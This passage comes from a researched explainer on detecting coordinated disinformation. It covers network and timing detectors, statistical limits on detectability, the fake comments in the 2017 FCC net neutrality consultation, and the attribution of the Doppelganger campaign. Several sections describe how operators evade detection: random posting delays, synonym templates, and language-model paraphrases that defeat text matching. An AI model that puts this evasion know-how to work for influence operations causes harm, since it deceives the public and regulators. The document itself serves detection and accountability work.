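These comparisons do not show whether a detector trained on old campaigns will identify a new one. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this on ten campaigns that Twitter had exposed and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, security researchers, and randomly chosen accounts.

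Their software classified the combined activity of a community rather than individual accounts. For each day it built six networks from actions such as sharing the same link or hashtag, in most cases within one minute. It measured seven properties of each network, including the number of accounts and the size of the largest connected group, and passed the 42 resulting numbers to a random forest. In the easier test, the software had been trained on earlier activity by the same communities. In the harder test, it had to classify a campaign or an ordinary community that was not in its training data. The table shows the results for classifying one week of activity at a time.

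| Test | Campaigns and ordinary communities | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 and 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 and 15 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 and 18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.71 mostly because the software raised more false alarms. Recall dropped by about ten percentage points, but precision dropped by almost 40 points. In the last row, which is closer to real conditions, where campaigns are rare, nearly three in four alarms were false. The software for that row was also trained on two campaigns instead of five, so the lower base rate doesn't explain the whole decline.

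Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the software most often mistook an ordinary community for a campaign. Three had obvious causes. Congress was reacting to the State of the Union address and then to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and members of the British parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven were fairly quiet days with no obvious cause. The test may understate the problem, because the 15 or 18 "ordinary communities" were repeated samples of at most four real ones, whereas a platform has to deal with thousands of fan clubs, unions and churches.

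### How strong the signal has to be

All the methods so far share a weakness because grouping software returns groups for any network, including a random one. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues asked how synchronised a group must be before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

They first gave every pair of accounts a score. For each item that both accounts used, they averaged the gaps between one account's action and the other's next action. They then randomised the times 100 times and counted how often the average gap came out at least as short. This gives a p-value for each item, and a standard formula, Fisher's method, combines these into one p-value for the pair. The score is:

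score = −ln(p) − 1

Two independent accounts score 0 on average. A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6. A campaign's signal is the average score over all pairs of its accounts, with pairs that have no item in common counted as 0. A few perfectly synchronised pairs therefore don't produce a strong signal if the other pairs have no item in common.

Now suppose that k accounts out of n are coordinating. For groups that are small compared with the population, no test is reliable when the signal is below about:

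√(2 × ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

With 50 coordinated accounts among 10,000, ln(200) is 5.30, and the limit is √(10.6/49), or about 0.47. Below it, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the campaign add up to at least 34% for any test, compared with 100% for pure guessing. Iannucci and colleagues call this regime "impossible", which is a strong word when both errors might be 17% at the threshold, though the errors grow as the signal weakens.

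Above that limit a test may exist in principle but take too long. The obvious approach is to check every possible group of 50, and 10,000 accounts contain about 3 × 10^135 such groups. The team therefore studied two fast tests. One adds up all the scores and checks whether the total is too high. For it to work, the signal must exceed about:

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) = 14,141 / 2,450 ≈ 5.77

The other, a spectral test, arranges the scores in a table with a row and a column for every account and measures the strongest overall pattern in it, known as the largest eigenvalue. The campaign adds its signal times (k − 1) to that pattern, and this has to exceed √n to stand out from the noise. The limit is therefore:

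√n / (k − 1) = 100 / 49 ≈ 2.04

Detection is "easy" if the signal is above the lower of these two limits, which is 2.04 here, and "hard" if it is between 0.47 and 2.04. For a group this small, "hard" means only that these two fast tests fail, because nobody has proved that all other fast tests would fail too. Between 0.47 and about 0.66, nobody has proved that even the exhaustive search would succeed.

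The same formulas, and a further limit for large groups, show how much group size and search size matter.

| Coordinated accounts | Accounts examined | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Large campaigns need very little synchrony to be detected, and the hard regime disappears for 500 accounts. The last row gives some support for starting an investigation from a tip. Narrowing the search from 10,000 to 1,000 accounts cuts the signal that the fast tests need by more than two thirds, provided the smaller set still contains the campaign.

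Identifying which accounts belong to a campaign is at least as hard as detecting whether one is present. The calculation also assumes that ordinary pairs score 0 on average, which may not be true of real ones. If the average were 0.012 for every pair among 10,000 accounts, it would add about 120 to the largest eigenvalue, more than the 100 a campaign needs to contribute. The spectral test could then detect a group where none existed.

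### Four definitions of coincidence

That average of 0.012 is a real figure for control accounts, from one of the stricter of the four null models that Iannucci and colleagues tried. All four models keep every account's actions on every item and change only the times. For example, two people in Caracas might both repost a presidential speech three minutes after it appears, at eight in the evening.

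The uniform-modality model calculates how likely so short a gap would be if the reposts could have happened at any time between the first and last repost in the data. That period may cover years, so the gap looks very unlikely. The uniform-account model instead uses the period in which each account was active, which usually gives a similar result. The account-activity model keeps the date and draws a new hour from the times when the account usually posts on that day of the week. If both people usually post in the evening, the gap is less surprising. The item-virality model draws the new times from the moments when anyone in the data reposted the speech. If most people did so in the first ten minutes, a short gap is to be expected.

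The team applied each model to 199 cases. Each case used data on one operation, either from one of seven traces or from all seven pooled. The results varied widely.

| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No signal | Share easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 168 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 84% |
| Uniform-account | 162 | 26 | 10 | 1 | 81% |
| Account-activity | 107 | 24 | 51 | 17 | 54% |
| Item-virality | 72 | 13 | 14 | 100 | 36% |

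Every row covers the same campaigns. Whether they look easy to detect depends on how much ordinary behaviour the analyst puts down to chance, and none of the four models accounts for both daily habits and viral posts.

Sampling partly explains why 100 cases show no signal. The controls are only a sample of the people who were posting, so many items have just two users. If one acted at 9:00 and the other at 9:01, the item-virality model can only draw those two times again, so the random gap is always zero or one minute. It never exceeds the real gap, and the p-value is 1 however close together the two accounts acted. With everyone's posts in the data, the model might have detected a signal in many more cases.

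The uniform models have the opposite fault of making ordinary people look synchronised too. With all traces pooled, the average score of control pairs was typically 0.215 under the uniform-modality model, 18 times as high as under the account-activity model. But the uniform models separated campaign accounts from controls better, because they raised the campaigns' scores even more.

### Finding the right accounts

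Iannucci and colleagues tested the regimes in practice by using the spectral method to pick out campaign accounts and comparing the results with the labels. The median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in the easy cases, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible cases. The theory therefore separates hopeless cases from promising ones quite well, but detection is still far from reliable even in the easy cases.

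The best single trace was accounts reposting the same posts, with a median F1 of 0.62 under the uniform-account null model. The best of the 20 methods in the 2025 comparison had a median of 0.39. This difference may overstate the improvement, because 0.62 is the highest of 28 combinations of trace and null model. Across all single traces, the median was 0.40 under the uniform-account model and between 0.18 and 0.36 under the others.

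The spectral method also had help, because the team told it how many campaign accounts to look for. The older methods had help of another kind, since the 2025 comparison used the labels to choose the group that matched the campaign best. An investigator has neither. The team measured what knowing the size is worth by running a simpler search both ways in the easy cases. This search removes accounts one at a time to leave the most synchronised group it can. Without the true size, its median F1 was between 0.17 and 0.35, and with it between 0.28 and 0.67. (These figures ignore campaign accounts that left no usable trace.)

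An investigator also could not have sorted the cases into regimes beforehand, because the team calculated each signal from the labelled accounts and so had to know the campaign first. For a new case, an investigator can only use the formulas to work out what a group of a given size and signal would look like. That still helps when a search finds nothing and the investigator must decide whether this is good evidence that no such group exists.

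For anyone reading a report about a suspicious cluster, the most important result is that such clusters are common and often unrelated to the operation. To check whether the group found by the simpler search was denser than chance, the team shuffled the scores and ran the search again. Without the true size, the search returned a significantly dense group in 181 to 192 of the 199 cases, depending on the null model. But that group contained more campaign accounts than a random group of the same size would in only 84 to 143 cases.

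Pooling all seven traces made this worse. The groups that the spectral method found had a median precision between 0.04 and 0.22, so even under the best null model almost four in five of the accounts it picked were controls. These groups were also more synchronised than the real campaigns, with signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong. Some of them may have been coordinating, since the controls include spammers and probably fan clubs. In that case the method was right that there was coordination and wrong only about who was behind it, as a newspaper would be if it reported the cluster as a foreign operation.

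### Why seven traces add so little

In theory, combining M traces divides every detection limit by √M if a campaign leaves an equally strong and independent signal in each. With seven traces, the easy limit for 50 accounts among 10,000 would fall from 2.04 to 0.77, so a campaign too faint to detect in any one trace could be detectable in all seven together.

Pooling the traces put between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations in the easy regime, but all of these were already easy in at least one single trace. One reason Iannucci and colleagues give for the lack of improvement is that the formula assumes every pair of accounts can be compared on all seven traces, while the average pair had something in common on only 1.34. Under the same formula, seven traces would lower the limits by 62%, but 1.34 would lower them by only about 14%.

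The formula also assumes that every account in a campaign takes part in every kind of activity. In practice, some accounts repost while others reply or push hashtags. If 30 of a campaign's 50 accounts repost in close synchrony and the other 20 only write replies, adding the reply scores to the repost scores mixes a strong signal with a weak one. Pooling also brings in more control accounts, so there are more chances of finding the wrong group.

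The pooled results do have the advantage of depending less on how chance is defined. All four null models put the same operation in the same regime 65% of the time after pooling, compared with 22% for single traces.

Other teams have been more positive about combining traces. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) found that merging several traces into one network could lose groups that single traces had revealed, but that keeping the traces as separate, connected layers preserved nearly all of those groups. The winner of the 2025 comparison also kept its traces separate. But when Silva and colleagues took each pair's strongest trace instead of multiplying the p-values from all three, the AUC of their best method fell by at most 0.02 on any campaign. So having several traces may help mainly because one of them is likely to reveal the coordination,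 rather than because many weak clues add up to a strong one.

### Campaigns that did not hide

The crudest null models gave the best results, which Iannucci and colleagues treat as a warning about the test data. A model that ignores daily habits and viral news should misclassify ordinary accounts as campaign accounts. If it still separates them well, the campaign accounts in the test data must differ from the ordinary ones in some obvious way. The team writes that these accounts are "not hiding in the timing patterns of organic accounts".

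One possible reason is selection bias. The list includes only campaigns that Twitter caught, and Twitter may have caught them because of their timing.

The other possible reason is that the campaign accounts have much longer records than the controls. According to Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, the largest Russian campaign has 3,293 accounts with about 555 posts each, covering up to nine years, while its 31,303 controls have about 58 posts each.

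This difference alone can create a signal. Suppose two accounts share a link an hour apart. If both are controls whose posts all come from a single day, two random times in that day would be this close about 8% of the time, which gives a score of roughly 1.5. If both are campaign accounts with five years of posts, two random times would almost never be this close, and the score reaches 3.6, the most that one shared item can give. The two pairs behaved identically, but the campaign pair looks far more coordinated because the researchers had a longer record of it.

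Both explanations may be true. Trimming the campaign accounts' histories to match the controls' in dates and number of posts would help separate them, because an advantage that came only from longer records should then disappear. Until someone does this, this benchmark's high scores are best read as an upper estimate of how well timing methods would work against a careful opponent.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is for operators to hide synchronised posting. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls the timing of posts "trivially easy to change". If two accounts each wait a random time of up to 12 hours before reposting, their posts will appear within a minute of each other only about 0.3% of the time. But *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that when and how users act is increasingly the most stable signal available, since these patterns tend to persist even when the content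 is masked.

Whether a campaign can space out its posts probably depends largely on its goal. Pushing a hashtag into a trending list takes many posts at once, so random delays would defeat the purpose, but a campaign meant only to keep an opinion in circulation can spread its posts over a week with little loss of effect.

There is some evidence that posting habits have changed. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data from 2016 and 2024. Bursts of simultaneous posts on unrelated subjects were common in 2016 but had almost vanished in 2024, when they never exceeded three posts. Within a single narrative, simultaneous posting increased from one event in 2016 to 62.5% of posts in 2024. The paper interprets this as a move towards coordination around particular stories. But ordinary posts about one story also cluster when news breaks, and two datasets are not enough to tell whether tactics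 changed or the samples differed.

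## Copied text in the 2017 net neutrality comments

Two strangers can easily share the same article within a minute of each other, but they will hardly ever write the same paragraph. Copied text therefore looks like better evidence of coordination than timing. The largest test of this idea used public comments on a 2017 proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing down particular websites. The FCC received about 22 million comments, more than five times as many as in its previous consultation on the subject. Anyone could download them, and several analysts did. The New York attorney general, who could force companies to hand over their records, later established who was behind about three-quarters of the comments, so the analysts' findings can be checked against evidence that does not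 come from a platform.

### Four ways to match text

The simplest method is to search for exact duplicates. Software runs every comment through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, and counts the codes that occur more than once. Identical texts always get the same code, but adding a comma produces a completely different one.

Jaccard similarity tolerates small changes. The analyst cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words, then divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the number of different sequences in both texts together. Take two invented sentences:

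- The new rule will hurt small towns
- The new rule will harm small towns

Each contains six pairs of neighbouring words. They share four ("the new", "new rule", "rule will" and "small towns") and each has two of its own, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. With sequences of three words it is 2/8, or 0.25. Changing one word in a short sentence lowers the score sharply because it changes every sequence that includes the word. Small edits to longer texts have less effect. If someone adds 20 words to a 100-word form letter, the result still scores 99/119, or 0.83, against the original using word pairs.

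Both methods fail when a program generates comments from a template with swapped synonyms. The program keeps the frame of each sentence and picks one of several interchangeable words for each gap, so 13 gaps with three choices each give 1,594,323 different letters. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) quotes two such comments. One called "Obama's policy to take over the web" a betrayal of net neutrality, and the other called the previous administration's policy to control the Internet a betrayal of the open Internet. These two sentences share only four of their 22 word pairs, a score of 0.18, far below the score for the honest person who added a sentence to a form letter. An analyst can list the alternatives for each gap and count the comments that fit, but only after suspecting a template.

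Embeddings help with that by representing each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple version gives each word a list learned from the words that usually surround it, then averages the lists for all the words in a comment. "Hurt" and "harm" appear in similar sentences, so swapping them barely changes the average. But averaging ignores word order, so "keep the rules and reject the repeal" gets the same numbers as "reject the rules and keep the repeal". Newer models process whole sentences and avoid that mistake, but similar meaning still doesn't prove copying, because people who agree with each other also write comments that mean the same thing.

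### Kao's 1.3 million letters

In HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao analysed the whole collection. He first removed exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts. Clustering software then sorted these into nearly 150 groups by their averaged word embeddings. Other groups repeated the same language, but in the largest group in favour of repeal the wording kept changing while the tone and argument stayed the same. Kao lined up the matching words and found 1.3 million comments built from one template.

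The template also produced grammatical errors. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* (2019) quotes a common phrase that described Obama's order as "a exploitation of the open Internet". Software makes this kind of error when it inserts a noun beginning with a vowel after a fixed "a". A person might make the error once, but would be unlikely to repeat it in thousands of letters under different names.

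Two other analyses support the finding. Pew found 86,237 comments that had arrived in the same second on 24 May. All of them followed the pattern quoted above, though no two were identical. *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, by the data analytics firm Emprata, counted 1,384,893 variations of a single letter for repeal, probably the same template. Kao and Emprata each had some connection to the dispute. Kao disclosed having once been a summer clerk for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality, and the industry group Broadband for America had commissioned Emprata's work, according to Next TV's *BFA Study*. Their counts are nearly the same, which makes the number more credible.

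To estimate opinion among people who wrote their own comments, Kao also read a random 1,000 of the fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither duplicates nor part of a group. Three were clearly for repeal, which put support for the existing rules at 99.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.12% to 99.90%. Emprata's count of comments that appeared only once gives a similar figure of 98.5%. Both figures describe people who cared enough to write a comment, so they don't measure opinion among the general public.

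The 1,000 comments also could not show how well the sorting had worked. Kao read them to find out which side they took, and did not contact the supposed senders. The sample did not include anyone the software had wrongly grouped, such as a real person who wrote a short, conventional comment. Kao posted the data and code for others to check. Kao also acknowledged that there could be other explanations for the 1.3 million letters, and recommended looking at when the letters had arrived and which email addresses they used.

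### Following the uploads and the money

BuzzFeed News took up that suggestion and asked the FCC for its server logs, the nearest equivalent to a platform's login records. The FCC refused, but it did release records of who had uploaded comments in bulk. They showed that Shane Cory, founder of the political consultancy Media Bridge, had uploaded a batch of 1.9 million comments that included Kao's template letters. BuzzFeed then ran large samples of the email addresses through a service that tracks stolen data. In Cory's batch, 94% belonged to victims of a single data breach.

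Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate suggests that the commenters were real people. That would be a fair objection if the 94% match were the only evidence, but BuzzFeed News also had a comparison group, which Hamilton 68 lacked. No other major uploader's comments overlapped with this breach by more than 50%. The names and street addresses also matched the stolen file, including an address written with underscores instead of spaces. Nearly all of the other 6% reused people's details from about 100,000 comments filed a year earlier in a dispute about cable boxes. Media Bridge denied fraud and said it had submitted the comments professionally and under its own name.

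In May 2021, Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to her press release, reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021). A campaign against net neutrality submitted more than 8.5 million of these under real people's names, and another 9.3 million supported net neutrality under invented names. A 19-year-old college student in California used software to submit more than 7.7 million of the comments supporting net neutrality, according to Arbel's Associated Press report *New York Attorney General* (2021). Even with subpoena powers, the investigators could not identify who had sent the other 1.6 million.

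Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign for repeal. Internal documents showed that it wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". It did so through lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the plan for most of the comments was to show people a request to join the campaign next to offers of discounted films or free trials. But nearly every lead generator made up the responses. Fluent, the largest of those that settled, was responsible for about 4.8 million fraudulent comments.

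The attorney general also confirmed BuzzFeed's account of the template letters. Broadband for America had hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* (2021) reports that this firm copied about 1.4 million identities from the stolen file and about 100,000 from the earlier FCC dispute. The firm had said that its adverts persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. The attorney general's 2021 report did not name the firm, but BuzzFeed had already identified it as LCX Digital. The attorney general named LCX when it agreed to pay a penalty in 2023, according to The Independent.

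The investigators knew who had paid, but they found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law. However, they said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's part in it. Proving that a sponsor paid for a campaign therefore does not prove that the sponsor knew how the operator would run it.

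### How much the text had shown

| Comments | What the text showed | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.3 million for repeal | One template, disguised as separate letters | An advertising firm copied names from stolen data, and the industry paid |
| About 7 million more for repeal | Mostly exact copies of form letters | Lead generators invented people's consent, and the industry paid |
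| About 7.7 million for net neutrality | Nearly identical copies of one sentence | One student invented the senders |
| About 1.6 million for net neutrality | Nothing that identified a sender | Invented senders, operator unknown |

Measured against the attorney general's findings, the precision of Kao's text analysis on the template letters was close to 100%. But those 1.3 million comments were only 15% of the fake comments for repeal and 7% of all the fake comments. Kao suspected that there were several million more and named the next two largest letters for repeal as possible fakes, but could not prove it from their wording, because a fake form letter has the same words as a real one.

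Flagging every repeated comment would have been worse. Pew classed 94% of the comments, or about 20.4 million, as repeats. Even if these included all of the nearly 18 million fakes, the rule would also have flagged about 2.6 million comments that nobody showed to be fake, roughly two-thirds of all such comments. Its precision would then have been 87%, only slightly better than picking comments at random, because more than 80% of all the comments were fake.

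Text matching can also miss a campaign because of a small technical choice. According to Emprata, the most common comment was a single sentence supporting net neutrality, with 7,569,190 copies, almost certainly submitted by the student. According to Pew, a different comment was the most common, with 2.8 million copies. The difference may come from how each analysis handled signatures. Emprata seems to have replaced each name with a placeholder, while Pew treated two comments as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.95. In a sentence this short, different names are enough to lower the cosine similarity of the word counts to about 0.90, while a long letter with the same change would easily stay above 0.95. This explanation is likely but not certain, because Pew compared characters rather than words.

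The student's comments were easier to spot from their email addresses. More than 7.75 million comments, nearly all for net neutrality and nearly identical, used addresses from a disposable email service's domains. Emprata counted 444,925 comments listing Russian postal addresses and 433,033 listing German ones. Filers typed in these addresses themselves and nobody verified them, so they do not show that anyone in Russia or Germany took part.

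### Signed, stolen and invented names

An identical letter may come from a supporter who signed it, which is ordinary politics, but it may also come from a company that used a supporter's name without asking or from someone who made up the name. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) found that 25 phrases were enough to identify 90% of a sample of the comments, a sign that many people on both sides had used form letters or appeared to.

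Real form letters can look very suspicious. At 2:57:15 pm on 19 July 2017, the FCC received 475,482 comments in a single second, nearly all of them variations on a text from the website Battle for the Net. Any test for synchronised posting would have flagged them. But Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind the site, explained in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that it had collected the comments and sent them in one file through the FCC's bulk upload, as the FCC encouraged groups to do. It said it would have shown the records to Pew, whose report it was criticising, if Pew had asked. Pew had written that there was nothing inherently wrong with bulk filing. Rainie, replying for Pew, accepted that two of the group's criticisms had identified inaccuracies, but said its other points mischaracterised the report.

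The lead generators' comments, like Battle for the Net's, reached the FCC in large batches of identical text. The two sets differ in whether the people named consented, which can't be determined from the wording. Researchers can check by asking those people. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017) describes how the research group Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters the comments filed in their names. Of those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal said they had not sent the comment, compared with 4% of the supporters of net neutrality.

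The survey gave excellent evidence of stolen names more than three years before the attorney general's report. But it was very misleading about the pro-neutrality side, because it could not get replies from invented people. Its 4% figure covered only real people who replied. The attorney general counted 9.3 million fake comments for net neutrality, about 71% of the 13.1 million that Emprata found. Bounced emails were a better clue to the invented commenters, and the survey team did notice that many addresses on the pro-neutrality side were fake.

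Checks on data quality erred in the opposite direction. Emprata tested a large sample of the postal addresses and found that 84% of those on comments for repeal were valid, compared with 68% on comments against it. Fake comments filed under stolen identities looked more authentic than real ones because they used genuine addresses. Emprata also tried removing comments with disposable email addresses, which excluded invented people but kept impersonated ones, and 61% of the remaining comments favoured repeal.

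Asking people whether they submitted a comment is also error-prone, because they can forget what they signed. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a study by the US Congress's auditors, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, between 5% and 30% said they had not made the comment. A few denials are therefore weak evidence of fraud, but forgetfulness could not plausibly explain a denial rate of 88%.

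### When a language model writes every letter

Shortly after the attorney general's report, Farrell and Schneier argued in the essay *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that artificial intelligence would make it possible to mass-produce convincing comments. A language model can write each letter from scratch, without a template's repeated phrases or errors such as "a exploitation".

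Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured what this does to text matching. They used a language model to write campaigns about fictional events and, without posting them online, added them to a dataset of real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part. Each campaign channel also contained ordinary posts as cover.

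Matching identical text found copied campaigns perfectly, but it did no better than guessing (AUC 0.36 to 0.53) when every channel had its own paraphrase. Comparing words and word pairs did better, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80. This rose to 0.86 to 0.93 when the messages named an invented organisation, because unusual names are hard to paraphrase. Embeddings found every campaign that pushed its message frequently (AUC 1.00), even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

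Two quieter campaigns were harder to detect. The AUC for embeddings was still 0.94 and 0.87, but on average at most one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. For the harder of the two, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the 195 ordinary channels. That is about 32 false alarms, which gives a precision of 20%.

The errors also fell mainly on certain communities. In that test, the detector flagged 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels and 29% of open-source intelligence channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to channels relaying the same news agencies or echoing each other. Like people who sign form letters, these channels repeat material openly and for ordinary reasons.

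A public consultation would probably be harder still. The Telegram detector adds up similarities over many posts by each channel, but most people send a regulator only one letter. Two letters with the same meaning may come from two people who object to the same proposal. Kao's group of "organic" comments would also be much less useful, because a letter could be unique without a person having written it.

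Authorship analysis might instead identify a campaign by its writing style, comparing habits such as punctuation, spelling and the use of small words like "of" and "but". It works best with long texts by known writers, but comments are often only a sentence or two. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised machine-written text with only 50% to 52% accuracy, and notes that software is also unreliable on short texts.

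A simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis provides some contrary evidence. They had a language model imitate 100 of the Telegram channels, and a classifier that looked at short runs of characters distinguished the imitations from the channels' real posts with an AUC of 0.96. Part of this came from changes in the news, since real posts from an earlier period were also distinguishable, with an AUC of 0.66. The classifier had also learned from examples of this particular model imitating these channels, which an investigator would rarely have. Recognising a model also doesn't identify its user, so authorship analysis may link a lobbying firm and a pensioner who both asked the same model for help with a letter.

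Honest use of these models may also make matching by meaning less useful. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns among simulated ordinary channels, which resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, the AUC for embeddings fell to around 0.6. Some of the drop occurred because the campaign channels also published more cover posts in this test. Some simulated channels repeated the campaign's message in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

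*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, looks for signals across many messages instead of classifying them one at a time. It combines similarity of meaning, variety of vocabulary, repeated rhetoric and bursts of posting. This approach is sensible, but most of these signals still depend on the text.

Much of the evidence in the FCC case did not depend on how the comments were worded. Better writing would have hidden the template from Kao, but Media Bridge's name would still have been in the bulk upload records, and the email addresses would still have matched the stolen file. The people whose names LCX used would still have said they never sent a comment.

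## Naming the sponsor: Doppelganger and Ghostwriter

The New York attorney general found out who had paid for the fake net neutrality comments by subpoenaing American companies. Foreign governments don't answer subpoenas, so investigators usually have to infer their role from servers, working methods and political motives. Internal documents later confirmed most of what early investigators had suspected about Doppelganger, a campaign aimed at European audiences. Germany blamed Russia for Ghostwriter, another campaign aimed at Europeans, but ten weeks later the security company Mandiant linked the hackers to Belarus.

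### Fifty cloned news sites

In the summer of 2022, Facebook users in Germany began seeing links to fake pro-Russian articles that appeared to come from Der Spiegel or Bild. The pages copied the real sites' design but had addresses such as spiegel.ltd. After two German news outlets published the first leads, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) counted more than 50 such addresses imitating 17 news organisations in *Doppelganger*, a report for EU DisinfoLab. Some of the links took visitors from outside Germany to a Grimm fairy tale instead.

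Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* explains how the Swedish foundation found the servers. Some clones used Cloudflare, which sits between a website and its visitors and conceals the server's address. But a secure website needs a digital certificate that names its domain, and search engines for certificates record which server presented it. Qurium looked up the clones' certificates and found that the sites shared a few servers. One server in Dallas hosted clones of both the Frankfurter Allgemeine and Die Welt. Fifteen videos from different clones also followed the same file-naming pattern. Qurium concluded that a single actor probably ran the sites, but noted that one suspected clone shared none of this infrastructure.

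The evidence for that actor's identity was much weaker. The operators had bought some domains through a Russian registrar, the videos' original file names were in Russian, and the content matched Russian propaganda. The videos' metadata contained three time zones, and Qurium matched one of them, GMT+8, to the Irkutsk region of Siberia. But China, Singapore and Western Australia also use GMT+8, and anyone can change a computer's clock. The sites used Keitaro, a commercial ad-tracking program, to track each fake article as a separate campaign. Qurium took this as a hint that the operators had to report results to a supervisor or client.

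Alaphilippe and colleagues thought people in Russia were involved but made no formal attribution. They could not entirely rule out a false flag, an operation designed to make someone else look responsible.

Facebook's owner, Meta, had better evidence. It removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 Pages and said that the network came from Russia (Meta, 2022). On 15 December it added that it had linked the network to two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a political consultancy. It named them in a single sentence, without publishing its evidence for the link, and did not name a sponsor. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* found that most platform takedowns likewise attribute campaigns to proxies rather than governments.

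The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024. By May, EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged that attribution "has been achieved", but the public still had to trust a company and several governments on the central point.

### Notes from the Presidential Administration

That changed in September 2024, when the US government seized 32 of the campaign's domains. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent described and attached internal SDA records. The records support separate claims about the operator and the sponsor.

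The best evidence about the operator is a set of at least 27 translation invoices that SDA held, which listed the translated files by name. One invoice from December 2023 listed six files, and all six names matched articles on fake Washington Post or Fox News sites. One file was named "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the corresponding article added "like a House of Cards". A contractor falsely taking credit for somebody else's campaign would have no obvious reason to hold the campaign's translation invoices.

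To identify the sponsor, the affidavit relies mainly on notes by SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, about at least 20 meetings of the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In them, a person called "SVK" approves some ideas and rejects others, and participants prepare reports for him. The FBI agent identified SVK as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff, based on the initials, the first name Sergey elsewhere in the notes, and SVK's evident authority. This inference is strong because few people with those initials could have led such meetings.

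The records confirmed several guesses from 2022. The first meeting in the notes took place on 16 April, seven weeks before the operators registered the first clone that Qurium found. In July the participants decided to concentrate on Germany, which fits the eight German outlets on Qurium's list. The reports for SVK also support Qurium's guess about a client, which the tracking software alone could not have established.

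Other early ideas needed correcting. The "single actor" behind the clones was two closely connected companies in adjacent Moscow buildings. According to the Justice Department, a third organisation, ANO Dialog, ran a parallel set of invented news brands, such as Recent Reliable News, whose articles sometimes also appeared on the clones. The three time zones in the videos were a poor guide to the operator's address. None of them was Moscow's GMT+3, and Irkutsk is more than 4,000 kilometres from Moscow. Subcontractors may have edited the videos in Irkutsk, but an investigator searching for a company there would have missed both SDA and Structura.

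An affidavit is still one side's account. The agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and no defendant cross-examined him. In the Justice Department's announcement, the deputy attorney general went further than he had, saying that the companies had acted "at Putin's direction". The affidavit's summary attributes direction and control to the Presidential Administration, and to Kiriyenko in particular. According to one note, the participants had "reported to the President about the project", which suggests that Putin knew of it but does not show that he gave the orders.

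### A contractor grading its own work

Journalists received a large leak of SDA files in the same month. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in which Gambashidze sits at a computer in a hoodie labelled "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". These figures are not reliable measurements, because SDA was selling its services to officials who could not easily check what they had bought.

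The affidavit includes an SDA proposal for 200 Twitter accounts, four for each American state, half of them dormant at first. Together, the accounts were to gain a million subscribers within a year. If only the 100 active accounts contributed, each would have needed 10,000. The proposal shows what SDA offered to do, so a reader who takes it as a record of completed work will greatly overestimate the campaign.

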